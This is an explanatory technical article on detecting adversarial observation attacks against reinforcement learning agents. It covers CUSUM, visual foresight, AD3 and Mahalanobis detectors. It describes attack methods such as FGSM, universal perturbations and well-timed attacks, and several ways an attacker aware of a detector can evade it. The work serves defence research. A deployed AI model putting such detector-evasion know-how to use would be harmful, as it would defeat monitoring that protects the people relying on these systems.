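# Anomaly detection as a defence against manipulated observations in reinforcement learning

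## How false observations mislead an agent, and what a detector does about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. These agents play video games, control simulated robots and steer vehicles. They choose their actions from observations (camera frames, joint readings, GPS positions), so anyone who can alter the observations can make a well-trained agent fail without changing the agent or its environment. One defence is anomaly detection, in which a second program, the detector, learns what observations, actions or transitions look like in normal operation and raises an alarm when its input departs from that pattern.

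The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers detection alongside other defences, namely several kinds of robust training, most of which change how the agent learns. A detector leaves the agent unchanged, so an operator can add one to an agent that somebody else trained. However, a detector doesn't improve the agent's actions. It only reports that something is wrong, and somebody has to decide what to do next.

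### The agent and the attack

Walker2d is a standard test problem in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward without falling. At each time step the world is in some *state* s, here 17 numbers for the positions and velocities of the robot's parts. The agent receives an *observation* of that state and picks an *action*, a set of torques at the joints, and the simulator computes the next state. The *policy* π is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. The agent also receives a *reward* at each step, a number that rises with forward speed. An *episode* is one run, from the start until the robot falls or time runs out, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions in it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones reduced by a discount factor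 γ a little below 1. The *value* V(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. A robot in mid-stride may receive the same reward at that instant as one tipping past the point of recovery, but its state has a much higher value.

In the standard reinforcement learning problem, the agent observes the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) formalises the case where an attacker alters that observation. The attacker is a function ν that takes the true state s and gives the agent ν(s) instead. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the environment transitions from s. This is called an *observation attack*. It leaves the environment's state unchanged and does harm only through the actions the agent chooses.

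An attacker with no limits could show the agent the same image forever, so the definition restricts ν(s) to a set B(s) of permitted false observations. The usual set is B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε}, which contains every observation whose coordinates are all within ε of their true values. The number ε is the *perturbation budget*. Budgets from different papers are hard to compare because they may use different scales. Zhang and colleagues apply theirs to normalised coordinates, whereas *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies it to raw sensor units, where 0.05 may be a large change for one sensor and a negligible one for another.

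When Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a budget of 0.05, a standard Walker2d agent's reward fell from about 4,620 per episode to 4,480. Under the strongest of their five attacks, which changed the observations by the same amount but in a different direction, it fell to 914. In the Atari game Pong, changes of at most one grey level in 255 took an agent from winning every point (+21) to losing every point (−21).

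They also showed that the largest drop in value over all states is at most a constant times the largest distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. An attack that leaves the action probabilities unchanged therefore does not reduce the value, however odd the observations look, which is one reason to build detectors that monitor the policy's actions as well as its observations. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while no two values can differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only where the two sets of action probabilities differ by about 1% or less.

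Training can recover part of the score lost to an attack. A penalty that keeps the policy's actions steady under small input changes raised the Walker2d score under the strongest attack from 914 to 2,468, about half of the 4,912 that the same agent earned undisturbed. Plain adversarial training, in which the agent practises under attack, produced an agent with a negative score even when nobody attacked it. A detector is still useful in practice because robust training leaves a gap between the attacked and undisturbed scores.

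The first demonstrations date from 2017. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied a fast gradient method from image classification to agents trained with three different algorithms on four Atari games. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more in many cases. That limit is a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the altered frame would round back to the original if stored that way. The attacker must therefore alter the input between the stored image and the network. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017), an independent study of Pong, found that a crafted change of 0.001 did damage that random noise of 0.02 did not. It also found that an attacker who altered frames only when the agent's value estimate was high, and a point was near, did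 far more harm than one who altered every tenth frame, although both altered a similar number per episode (about 120 and 125). A detector may therefore have only a small share of the frames to work from.

An observation attack requires access to the channel between sensor and policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* that attackers usually lack this access. They instead trained an opponent that beat simulated humanoid robots by moving strangely. This attack changes the world, and the robots still observe it accurately, so it falls outside the definition of an observation attack.

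### Building a detector

To build a detector, the designer first runs the trained agent in its normal setting, without attacks, and records what it observes and does. The designer uses these recordings to fit a *score*, a number that stays low on ordinary input and rises on unusual input. Detectors differ mainly in what they score, such as how badly a model predicted the next observation or how unusual the chosen action is. The designer then sets a *threshold* above most of the scores from other normal episodes, which are kept out of the fitting because scores on the data used for fitting are too low. Finally, the designer chooses a *contingency action*, which the system takes after an alarm. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a car that parks itself at the roadside and a computer network that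 escalates to its security staff. Some systems instead try to repair the flagged observation and carry on.

This procedure uses no examples of attacks, which is an advantage because a detector trained on such examples may learn to detect only those attacks. Its weakness is that the score measures distance from normal data, and an input can be unlike that data, or *out-of-distribution* (OOD), without being an attack. Nasvytis and colleagues separate sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from semantic ones, which change how the environment behaves. Observation attacks and dust on the lens are both sensory anomalies. The difference between them may not matter much for deciding whether a car should pull over, but it matters more to whoever has to explain the alarm or reset it repeatedly. The detector can also miss attacks, because some attackers design their false observations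 to be statistically indistinguishable from normal ones.

### Counting errors

At a given threshold, a detector's *false positive rate* is the share of normal inputs it flags, and its *true positive rate* is the share of attacked inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient for ranking detectors, but, as Nasvytis and colleagues observe, it doesn't show which threshold to use. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also have very different true positive rates at low false positive rates, where a detector would have to operate in practice. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial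 Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore ask designers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

In reinforcement learning, a detector's false positive rate can be measured per step or per episode, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a detector flags 1% of normal steps. If the steps are independent, a normal episode of 200 steps has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of raising no false alarms, so about 87% of normal episodes would contain at least one. To reduce that to 1% of episodes, the detector could flag only about one normal step in 20,000.

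This calculation assumes for simplicity that false alarms are independent. They actually cluster, because neighbouring observations resemble each other, and in the extreme case all the flagged steps could fall within 1% of the episodes. Nobody can convert the per-step false-alarm rate into a per-episode rate without data on this clustering.

True positives accumulate in the same way. A detector that catches only 10% of attacked steps will, again assuming independence, flag at least one in 99.5% of episodes that contain 50 attacked steps. The alarm may still come after the robot has fallen over, so Nasvytis and colleagues also report *detection time*, the average number of steps before the alarm.

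### Adding up small excesses

A threshold on single scores ignores history. An attack that nudges every score up a little can stay below it for a whole episode, although the run of slightly high scores would look very unlikely to anyone who saw them together. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that keeps the history in one running number:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (Aₜ − Ā) − k), starting from S₀ = 0, with an alarm as soon as Sₜ > h.

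Here Aₜ is the anomaly score at step t, Ā is its average in normal operation, k is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation, and h is the threshold. The floor at zero prevents a long run of low scores from building up a negative total that would hide a later attack.

Suppose an attack raises every score to 0.3 above normal, and the detector uses an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 2. Each step adds 0.2 to the running sum, which first exceeds the threshold at step 11, when it reaches 2.2 and triggers the alarm. A detector that judged each step alone and tolerated excesses of up to 0.5 would never have detected this attack. A single score 1.5 above normal raises the sum only to 1.4, below the threshold, and each normal score after that reduces it by 0.1.

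The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend an allowance of half the shift one hopes to catch, and note that a larger threshold h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. An attacker who knows the allowance can avoid detection by keeping each score's rise above normal smaller than the allowance. Scores that stay 0.1 above normal, for example, add nothing to the sum, however long the episode lasts.

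Nasvytis and colleagues drop the allowance and rely on calibrating the threshold h. They run the sum over each held-out normal episode, record its peak, and set h so that only 1% of the peaks exceed it. Their target is therefore a false-alarm rate per episode. With 300 normal episodes, such a threshold depends on the three highest peaks. Their printed pseudo-code omits the floor at zero during calibration but applies it at run time. The floor can raise the sum but never lower it, so the detector could give false alarms in more than the intended 1% of normal episodes.

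### The attacker who knows about the detector

An *unaware attacker* targets the policy without accounting for the detector. An *aware attacker* knows the detector and looks for observations that fool both the detector and the policy. Much of the literature calls this second kind of attack "adaptive". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker.

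Testing a detector against an attacker unaware of it shows only whether an existing attack happens to leave traces that the detector picks up. A real opponent who meets a detector will look for attacks that leave no such traces, and the test cannot show whether any exist. Researchers working on image classifiers learned this over several years, and their experience is the main reason to treat an attacker who knows about the detector as the proper test.

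Carlini and Wagner took ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector, a network with an extra output class for attacked images, caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. Attackers who did know evaded it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

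Some of the individual failures bear directly on anomaly detection. One detector looked for unusual activity along directions in which normal images barely vary. It worked on handwritten digits because the attacks had disturbed border pixels that are almost always exactly zero in that dataset, but on small colour photographs the difference between normal and attacked images disappeared. Another detector estimated how typical an image's internal features were, and it rated 80% of the attacked photographs as more typical than the originals. The hardest of the ten to evade ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers differed. It still caught 60% of the attempts in Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed with knowledge of the detector, which on its own would have suggested partial success. Their second attack succeeded 98% of the time,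 though on the photographs it needed changes about five times larger than before (still invisible to the eye).

Carlini and Wagner also tested attacks made without full knowledge of the detector. They built the attacks against a copy of the extra-class detector trained on one half of the data, then tried them on a detector trained on the other half. The attacks worked 98% of the time, so keeping the exact detector secret gave almost no protection.

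By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors, and broke them all. Most of the original teams had tried to attack their own defences, but often they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, with little thought for what was new in theirs. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, listed reasons the defence might fail, and attacked the complete system with the simplest method that could work. They checked that improving the attack's objective made the attack more likely to succeed, then revised it and tried again. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. A failed adaptive attack is therefore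 weak evidence that a defence works unless the attackers tried hard to break it.

### How much a detector could achieve in principle

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting attacked images is, in one precise sense, not much easier than classifying them correctly. Designers had turned to detection partly because it looked easier. A detector is robust here on an image at distance ε if it accepts and correctly labels the clean image and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects. From any such detector one can build a classifier that has no option to reject and is robust at distance ε/2.

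The construction turns a detector robust at distance ε into a classifier robust at ε/2. Given an input x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x, the classifier runs the detector and keeps its label if it accepts x̂. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. Such an input always exists, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of x, where the detector's label is correct whenever it accepts. The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although that detector may reject more clean images.

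The search is too slow on a real network for the resulting classifier to be deployed, but the construction is useful for checking claims about detectors. It needs no additional training data, and robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. The results claimed for one published detector implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier had 30%. Of the fourteen detectors that Tramèr checked, twelve implied a classifier far better than any in existence. Either their designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or they had tested their detectors against attacks that were too weak.

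The theorem still allows detection to work at up to twice the distance that classification can, which is a useful gain. It does not show that any particular detector fails, because the detector could be robust and the matching classifier merely impractical to run. The theorem also applies only when the distance between inputs obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover stickers or patches whose size is measured by area.

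*Learning to Verify* (2026) reiterates that detection can remain as hard as robust classification against a fully informed attacker, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes earlier detectors as heuristics that adaptive attackers routinely bypass. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses a better test, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier errs and the detector does not flag the input. At a 5% false positive rate, one of its scores used alone held up on 21–23% of inputs against an attacker aware of the detector, compared with about 93% when a second component was added. Given Tramèr's result, a number that high calls for more attempts to break the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that designers of defences for language models repeat the earlier mistake of testing mostly against fixed attacks.

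It is less clear how far the theorem applies to reinforcement learning, because it concerns single inputs that each have one correct label. An agent often has several acceptable actions, and its detector sees a sequence in which each observation should follow from the previous observation and action. An image detector lacks this evidence, and an attacker who must keep a whole trajectory consistent has a harder task. But the attacker can choose when to act, and a few bad actions may be enough for the attack to succeed. The habit of testing against weak attacks has certainly carried over to reinforcement learning. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that an agent can look robust merely because nobody tuned the attacks properly.

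## Checking the agent's actions: frame prediction and action statistics

An observation attack does harm only through the agent's actions, so a detector can check how the policy responds to an image instead of how odd the image looks. Two detectors for Atari agents work this way. Visual foresight runs the policy on the observed frame and on a prediction of that frame, and raises an alarm if the policy's outputs differ. The Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3) uses no images and checks whether the agent's sequence of actions is statistically normal.

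### Visual foresight

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a separate network to predict the current frame from the last few frames and the actions the agent took. At each step they run the policy on the observed frame xₜ and on the predicted frame x̂ₜ, and add up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities (the ℓ1 distance):

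D = Σₐ |π(a | x̂ₜ) − π(a | xₜ)|

D is 0 when the action probabilities match and 2 when no action has a positive probability in both sets. If D exceeds a fixed threshold H, the detector labels the frame as attacked. Scoring the prediction error itself, as other detectors do, would probably not work here, because the predictor's own errors are likely to be larger than the perturbations.

For example, a Pong agent's policy might give the actions up, stay and down probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 on the predicted frame. On a genuine frame, it might give 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, for a distance of 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10. On a frame altered to send the paddle the wrong way, it might give 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, for a distance of 0.65 + 0.05 + 0.60 = 1.30. Any threshold between 0.10 and 1.30 separates the two.

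The detector is weaker where the top two actions have nearly equal probabilities. Suppose the action probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 for the predicted frame and 0.42, 0.43 and 0.15 for the observed frame. An agent that always takes the most probable action now stays instead of moving up, but the distance is only 0.06. An attacker can swap the top two actions at a distance just above the gap between their probabilities. If the probabilities reflect how good the actions are, each swap does the agent little harm, but an attacker can make many of them.

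Lin and colleagues tested the detector on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the return of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. They trained the predictor on a million frames per game, recorded while the trained agent took a random action 30% of the time. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a version that repeats it in small steps, and a slower optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner. Each attack was limited to a perturbation of 0.003, about three quarters of one grey level. The attacker had full access to the policy, but none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

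Lin and colleagues compared visual foresight with three detectors designed for single images. One smooths the frame with a filter and checks whether the policy's output changes. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs the frame, built like the predictor but without the actions as input. The third randomly switches off parts of the policy's network, and is the kind of detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to evade. Visual foresight did better overall than all three.

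They report this result as precision-recall curves, without summary figures. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and here the attacker altered half of all frames. At that rate, a detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 95%. If the attacker altered one frame in a hundred, the same detector's precision would be 16%.

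The curves also count only attacks that changed the agent's action. This is reasonable, since the other attacks did no immediate harm, but it favours a detector that measures changes in the policy's output.

After an alarm, the agent can act on the predicted frame, much as other systems act on a frame cleaned by a trained denoiser. Lin and colleagues varied the share of attacked frames from none to all and found that the agent kept much of its reward even when a large share was attacked. Taking random actions after an alarm did not work nearly as well. The paper also reports these results as curves, averaged over five runs per game.

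Both uses depend on good predictions. In Pong, Lin and colleagues saved the predictor at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, and the versions with lower pixel error detected attacks better. Average pixel error may still be a poor guide in a game like Pong, because the ball covers only a few pixels and a predictor could leave it out with almost no effect on the average. Lin and colleagues expect the method to suit games and controlled indoor robotics, but say that extending it to the open world would be difficult.

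### When the earlier frames are altered too

The predictor works from past frames, which the attacker may also have altered. Lin and colleagues assume this does little damage, because a perturbation designed to fool the policy should have little effect on a different network. In their own test, they attacked 200 frames in a row, so the predictor soon had only altered frames to work from. The distance D stayed high throughout, which supports their assumption.

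Universal perturbations gave a different result. At 60 frames a second, an attacker on an Atari agent has about 16 milliseconds to act. FGSM takes only one or two milliseconds, but it computes a new perturbation for the agent's whole input, which is a stack of the last four frames, so the attacker would have to rewrite frames already in the agent's memory. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoided this by computing a single perturbation in advance and adding it to frames as they arrive, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

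To build the perturbation, the attacker copies the agent's network, records one episode, and keeps the states where the choice of action matters most. An algorithm goes through these states repeatedly. Wherever the current perturbation fails to change the action, the algorithm adds the smallest change that does, while keeping the perturbation within the budget. It stops once the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the states. For a DQN playing Pong, this took between half a minute and a little over two minutes.

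Tekgul and colleagues made two versions. UAP-S has a separate pattern for each of the four positions in the stack, and UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. They also adapted OSFW, an earlier attack that averages gradients over the first states of an episode and reuses the result. OSFW takes about five seconds to compute this during a game of Pong, so they made a version, OSFW(U), that computes it beforehand.

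They then rebuilt visual foresight and tested it on DQN agents in Pong and in Freeway, where the score is the number of road crossings. The table gives average scores over ten episodes with a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels.

| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
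| FGSM, new at every step | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| OSFW, computed during play | −20.0 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| OSFW(U), computed in advance | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |
| UAP-S, four patterns | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| UAP-O, one pattern | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |

Visual foresight recovered the whole Pong score under FGSM, even at a budget of 0.05. It recovered none of the Pong score under OSFW(U), although that attack did not take the predictor into account. In Freeway, it recovered more than half the score at the smaller budget, but at 0.05 the agent scored 0 under OSFW(U). The defence also lowered the Freeway score by two points when there was no attack, presumably because false alarms made the agent act on imperfect predictions.

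The rebuilt detector may differ from the original, since Tekgul and colleagues describe its test as a difference between action values, with a threshold of 0.01. They say its performance depends on this threshold and on the quality of the predictor, but they don't isolate the cause of the failures. One likely cause is that a frame predictor learns to copy the background forward and treats a fixed pattern as part of it, whereas FGSM's pattern changes at every step. Another is that only the newest of the four frames in the stack is predicted. The other three are observed, and if they contain the perturbation, the policy may choose the same wrong action on both stacks.

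In the same test, the robust training method of Zhang and colleagues kept the full Pong score against all five attacks at a budget of 0.01, but at 0.02 its average score was between −14.6 and −21.

The assumption that the predictor is unaffected is even weaker when an agent's policy and predictor share parts. *Dreamer* agents, for example, compress each observation into an internal state and use that state both to choose actions and to predict the future. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for such agents, treats the shared parts as a route by which one perturbation can affect the policy, the value estimates and the predictions. *BadWAM* (2026) studies attacks that disrupt a robot model's actions while keeping its predicted future close to normal.

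A defence could avoid relying on past frames from the same camera by comparing the image with readings from a sensor that the attacker can't reach. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the robot's location inferred from the image with the location measured by the robot's own position sensors. The two locations diverge when an adversarial patch is in view.

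### AD3 and the statistics of actions

AD3, which Tekgul and colleagues proposed in the same paper, relies on regular patterns in the sequence of a trained agent's actions, so it needs no frame predictor. For instance, an agent that has just moved its paddle up may usually move it up again.

The designer first runs the agent for 12 episodes without attacks and counts how often each action follows each action, which gives a table of probabilities for the next action given the current one. In a new episode, AD3 builds the same kind of table from the actions so far and compares it with the learned table using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The designer sets the threshold at or near the highest divergence seen in another 24 normal episodes.

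Suppose that after moving up, an agent in normal play moves up again, stays or moves down with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that under attack these become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The KL divergence of the attacked distribution from the normal one is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.55.

Small samples can also produce high values. If "up" has occurred only five times and the agent moved up again each time, which happens by chance in 17% of such cases, the divergence is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, without any attack. AD3 therefore ignores the start of each episode, usually the first 400 steps in Pong and Freeway and the first 60 in Breakout. It then requires a high divergence over a window of 200 steps, or 40 in Breakout. (The paper defines one further setting as the percentage by which the divergence must exceed the threshold, but its values, from 0.6 to 1.0, look more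 like the share of steps in the window that must exceed it.)

In Pong, the alarm can therefore come no earlier than about step 600, which is 40 seconds of play because these agents choose 15 actions a second. In Breakout, the earliest alarm comes at about step 100, and some attacked episodes were over by step 112.

Tekgul and colleagues tested AD3 against all five attacks at a budget of 0.01, on agents trained with DQN, A2C or PPO. In Pong, it made no errors in any of the 15 combinations of agent and attack. In Freeway, it made none in 12 of the 15. It performed worse in Breakout.

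| Game and agent | Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | FGSM | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Freeway, PPO | OSFW | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Freeway, PPO | OSFW(U) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Breakout, DQN | FGSM, OSFW, UAP-S, UAP-O | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, DQN | OSFW(U) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Breakout, A2C | UAP-S | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Breakout, PPO | OSFW, UAP-S, UAP-O | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes AD3 as detecting all known perturbations against such policies.

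Tekgul and colleagues attribute the low recall to the small share of actions that these attacks changed, as low as 20–30% in some Freeway episodes. An attack that changes few actions may also do little harm, and the PPO agent's Freeway score stayed high under OSFW(U). But AD3 also missed FGSM in two out of ten Freeway episodes with the DQN agent, and FGSM cut that agent's score from 34 to 0 when it was undefended.

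Each result comes from ten episodes, so perfect recall in a single combination is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence, though the 15 perfect Pong results together are much stronger evidence. The settings are a bigger concern because Tekgul and colleagues chose them separately for each game and agent by searching for the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and can only be computed with attacked episodes. AD3 learns its action statistics from normal play alone, but because its settings were tuned on attacks, it might do worse on a new one.

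AD3 doesn't repair anything, so the system has to stop or hand over control after an alarm. In Pong, Tekgul and colleagues suspended the game at the alarm and counted it as not lost, however far behind the agent was. By this measure, AD3 reduced losses from 100% to zero under all five attacks, at budgets of both 0.01 and 0.02. With visual foresight, the agent still lost every game under OSFW and OSFW(U).

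### Attackers who know that someone is checking the actions

Neither paper tested an attacker who knows about the detector. Lin and colleagues call defence against such an attacker an open problem and discuss two possible attacks. The attacker could start altering frames early enough to mislead the predictor as well as the policy, or could search for frames that make the predictor produce a misleading frame. They argue that the first attack would expose the attacker because it requires altering more frames. However, the detector measures only changes in the policy's output, which the early perturbations needn't affect. As for the second attack, they knew of no frame predictor that could produce a frame able to fool another network. But the predictor and the policy are both neural networks, so an attacker with access to both could search for inputs that make the predictor do this, using the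 same gradient methods that fool the policy alone.

Tekgul and colleagues designed AD3 for attacks that continue throughout an episode. They acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by altering fewer frames, but say this makes the attack less effective. That is doubtful if the attacker chooses the moments well, as Kos and Song did in Pong. Wu and colleagues also describe a study of air traffic control in which an attack at selected steps did about as much damage as a frequent one. Such attacks are harder for AD3 to detect because its statistics combine the few attacked steps with many normal ones. In the example above, if only 5% of the moves after "up" come from attacked steps, the divergence falls from 0.55 to about 0.002.

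A more basic weakness of AD3 is that it never checks whether an action suits the situation. If an attacker made the agent repeat the actions from a recorded normal game of Pong, the action statistics would look normal while the paddle missed the ball. Tekgul and colleagues themselves cite an attack by Hussenot and colleagues that steers the agent with universal perturbations, one prepared for each action.

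Later detectors for teams of agents take the situation into account, and their designers tested them against aware attackers. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) had each agent predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. An action's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its predicted probability to that of the most probable action, and a low average score raises an alarm. Against an unaware attacker who altered one agent's observations, the detector achieved an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.999 in four test settings.

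Their aware attacker was a reinforcement learning agent trained both to reduce the team's reward and to keep the scores normal. It controlled one team member's actions directly, which gave it more power than an attacker who manipulates observations. In three of the four settings, attacks that were harder to detect also did less damage. In the fourth, a game in which agents gather food together, the aware attacker did as much damage as one that ignored the detector, and the team caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have had too little in common for the agents to predict one another, or that the task may have required such exact cooperation that a small deviation could ruin it.

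The same team extended the method to continuous actions, such as motor torques, in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their detector predicts a normal distribution over a teammate's action and scores how far the real action falls from the distribution's centre. If the prediction is right, the average score in normal play is a known constant, so a CUSUM can add up deviations from that constant in either direction.

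In a task where simulated walkers carry a load together, an attacker unaware of the detector reduced the team's reward from −12.7 to −107.6, with an AUROC of 0.996. One attacker aware of the detector still reduced the reward to −96.9, and the AUROC fell only to 0.929. Knowledge of the detector therefore helped the attacker less than it had in the food-gathering game. A simple gradient attack on the walkers' actions, made without regard to the detector, reduced the reward to −42.7, about a third of the largest loss, and the AUROC against it was only 0.674. This result suggests that attacks can escape detection even when their impact is not very limited, contrary to what Kazari and colleagues conclude.

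## Measuring distance in the policy's internal features

The policy's network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an observation into an action. Some detectors record these activations in normal operation and check whether new ones fall in the same region. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed a detector of this kind, MDX, in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. MDX uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely each quantity normally varies. The paper applies it to random noise, adversarial attacks and observations from outside the agent's usual environment.

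### Distance to the nearest action

The detector reads the penultimate layer, the last one before the action scores. In a typical Atari agent this layer has several hundred activations, called features, and the score of each action is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The designer runs the trained agent without attacks, records the features and the chosen action at every step, and reduces the features to 50 dimensions. The next step is to sort the recorded states by action and fit a Gaussian to each group, with a mean μₐ and a covariance matrix Σₐ. For a new feature vector f, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of these Gaussians:

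M(f) = minₐ (f − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f − μₐ)

Sorting by action matters because an agent about to move left and one about to move right may have quite different features. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups would treat the empty space between them as normal.

Suppose there are only two features and one action, and the covariance matrix is diag(4, 1), so the features have variances of 4 and 1. A state offset from the mean by (2, 2) has a squared distance of 2²/4 + 2²/1 = 5. An offset of (2, 3) gives 2²/4 + 3²/1 = 10. With a threshold of 5.99, the detector accepts the first state and flags the second. It would also accept an offset of (4, 0), whose squared distance is 4, although that state is further from the mean in ordinary distance than the one it flagged.

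The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of the squares of independent standard Gaussian variables. If the features follow a Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, the squared distance to the mean has this distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. The threshold that 95% of normal states score below is 5.99 for two features and 67.5 for 50.

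### Is the smallest distance chi-squared?

A normal state comes from one of the Gaussians, and its distance to that Gaussian follows a chi-squared distribution. The detector uses the smallest distance over all the Gaussians, which can be lower but never higher. Zhang, Sun and colleagues treat this smallest distance as chi-squared too, which is correct only if the groups lie so far apart that the nearest Gaussian is always the one the state came from. Otherwise, normal states score lower than the theory predicts.

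An example with one feature shows the size of the error. Take two actions whose Gaussians both have a variance of 1, with means at 0 and 2, and a threshold of 3.84, which should flag 5% of normal states. With only the Gaussian at 0, the detector would flag any state below −1.96 or above 1.96. With both, it flags a state above 1.96 only if the state is also above 3.96, which almost never happens. The detector therefore flags about 2.5% of normal states, half the intended rate. False alarms are rarer, but the threshold is too high, so the detector misses attacks that a properly calibrated one would catch.

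Other errors raise the false positive rate. The designer has to estimate the mean and covariance from a limited number of recordings, and new states' distances tend to be larger when computed from these estimates than from the true values. *The Distribution of Robust Distances* (Hardin and Rocke, 1999) gives the distribution for this case, an F distribution. By its formula, a Gaussian fitted to 500 states with 50 features would flag about 16% of new normal states at the threshold meant for 5%. With 5,000 states, it would flag about 6%. This problem depends on the number of recordings for each action, so it is worst for actions the agent seldom takes. Real features also may not be Gaussian, and if extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian, the false positive rate will be even higher.

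Which error is larger will vary between agents, so a designer can't rely on the nominal 5%. The final version of the paper offers conformal inference as a remedy, which doesn't need the Gaussian assumption. In its usual form, the designer scores held-out normal states and sets the threshold by rank. With 999 held-out scores and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. This calibrates the smallest distance directly, whatever its distribution, as long as new normal states resemble the held-out ones. Conformal inference doesn't stop false alarms from clustering in time.

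### The robust variant

The ordinary mean and covariance are sensitive to outliers in the recordings. A few extreme states can stretch the fitted Gaussian until they look normal (masking), or pull the mean towards themselves so that ordinary states look extreme (swamping). Hardin and Rocke illustrate masking with a well-known artificial dataset of 75 points, 14 of them outliers, where distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance reveal only one of the 14.

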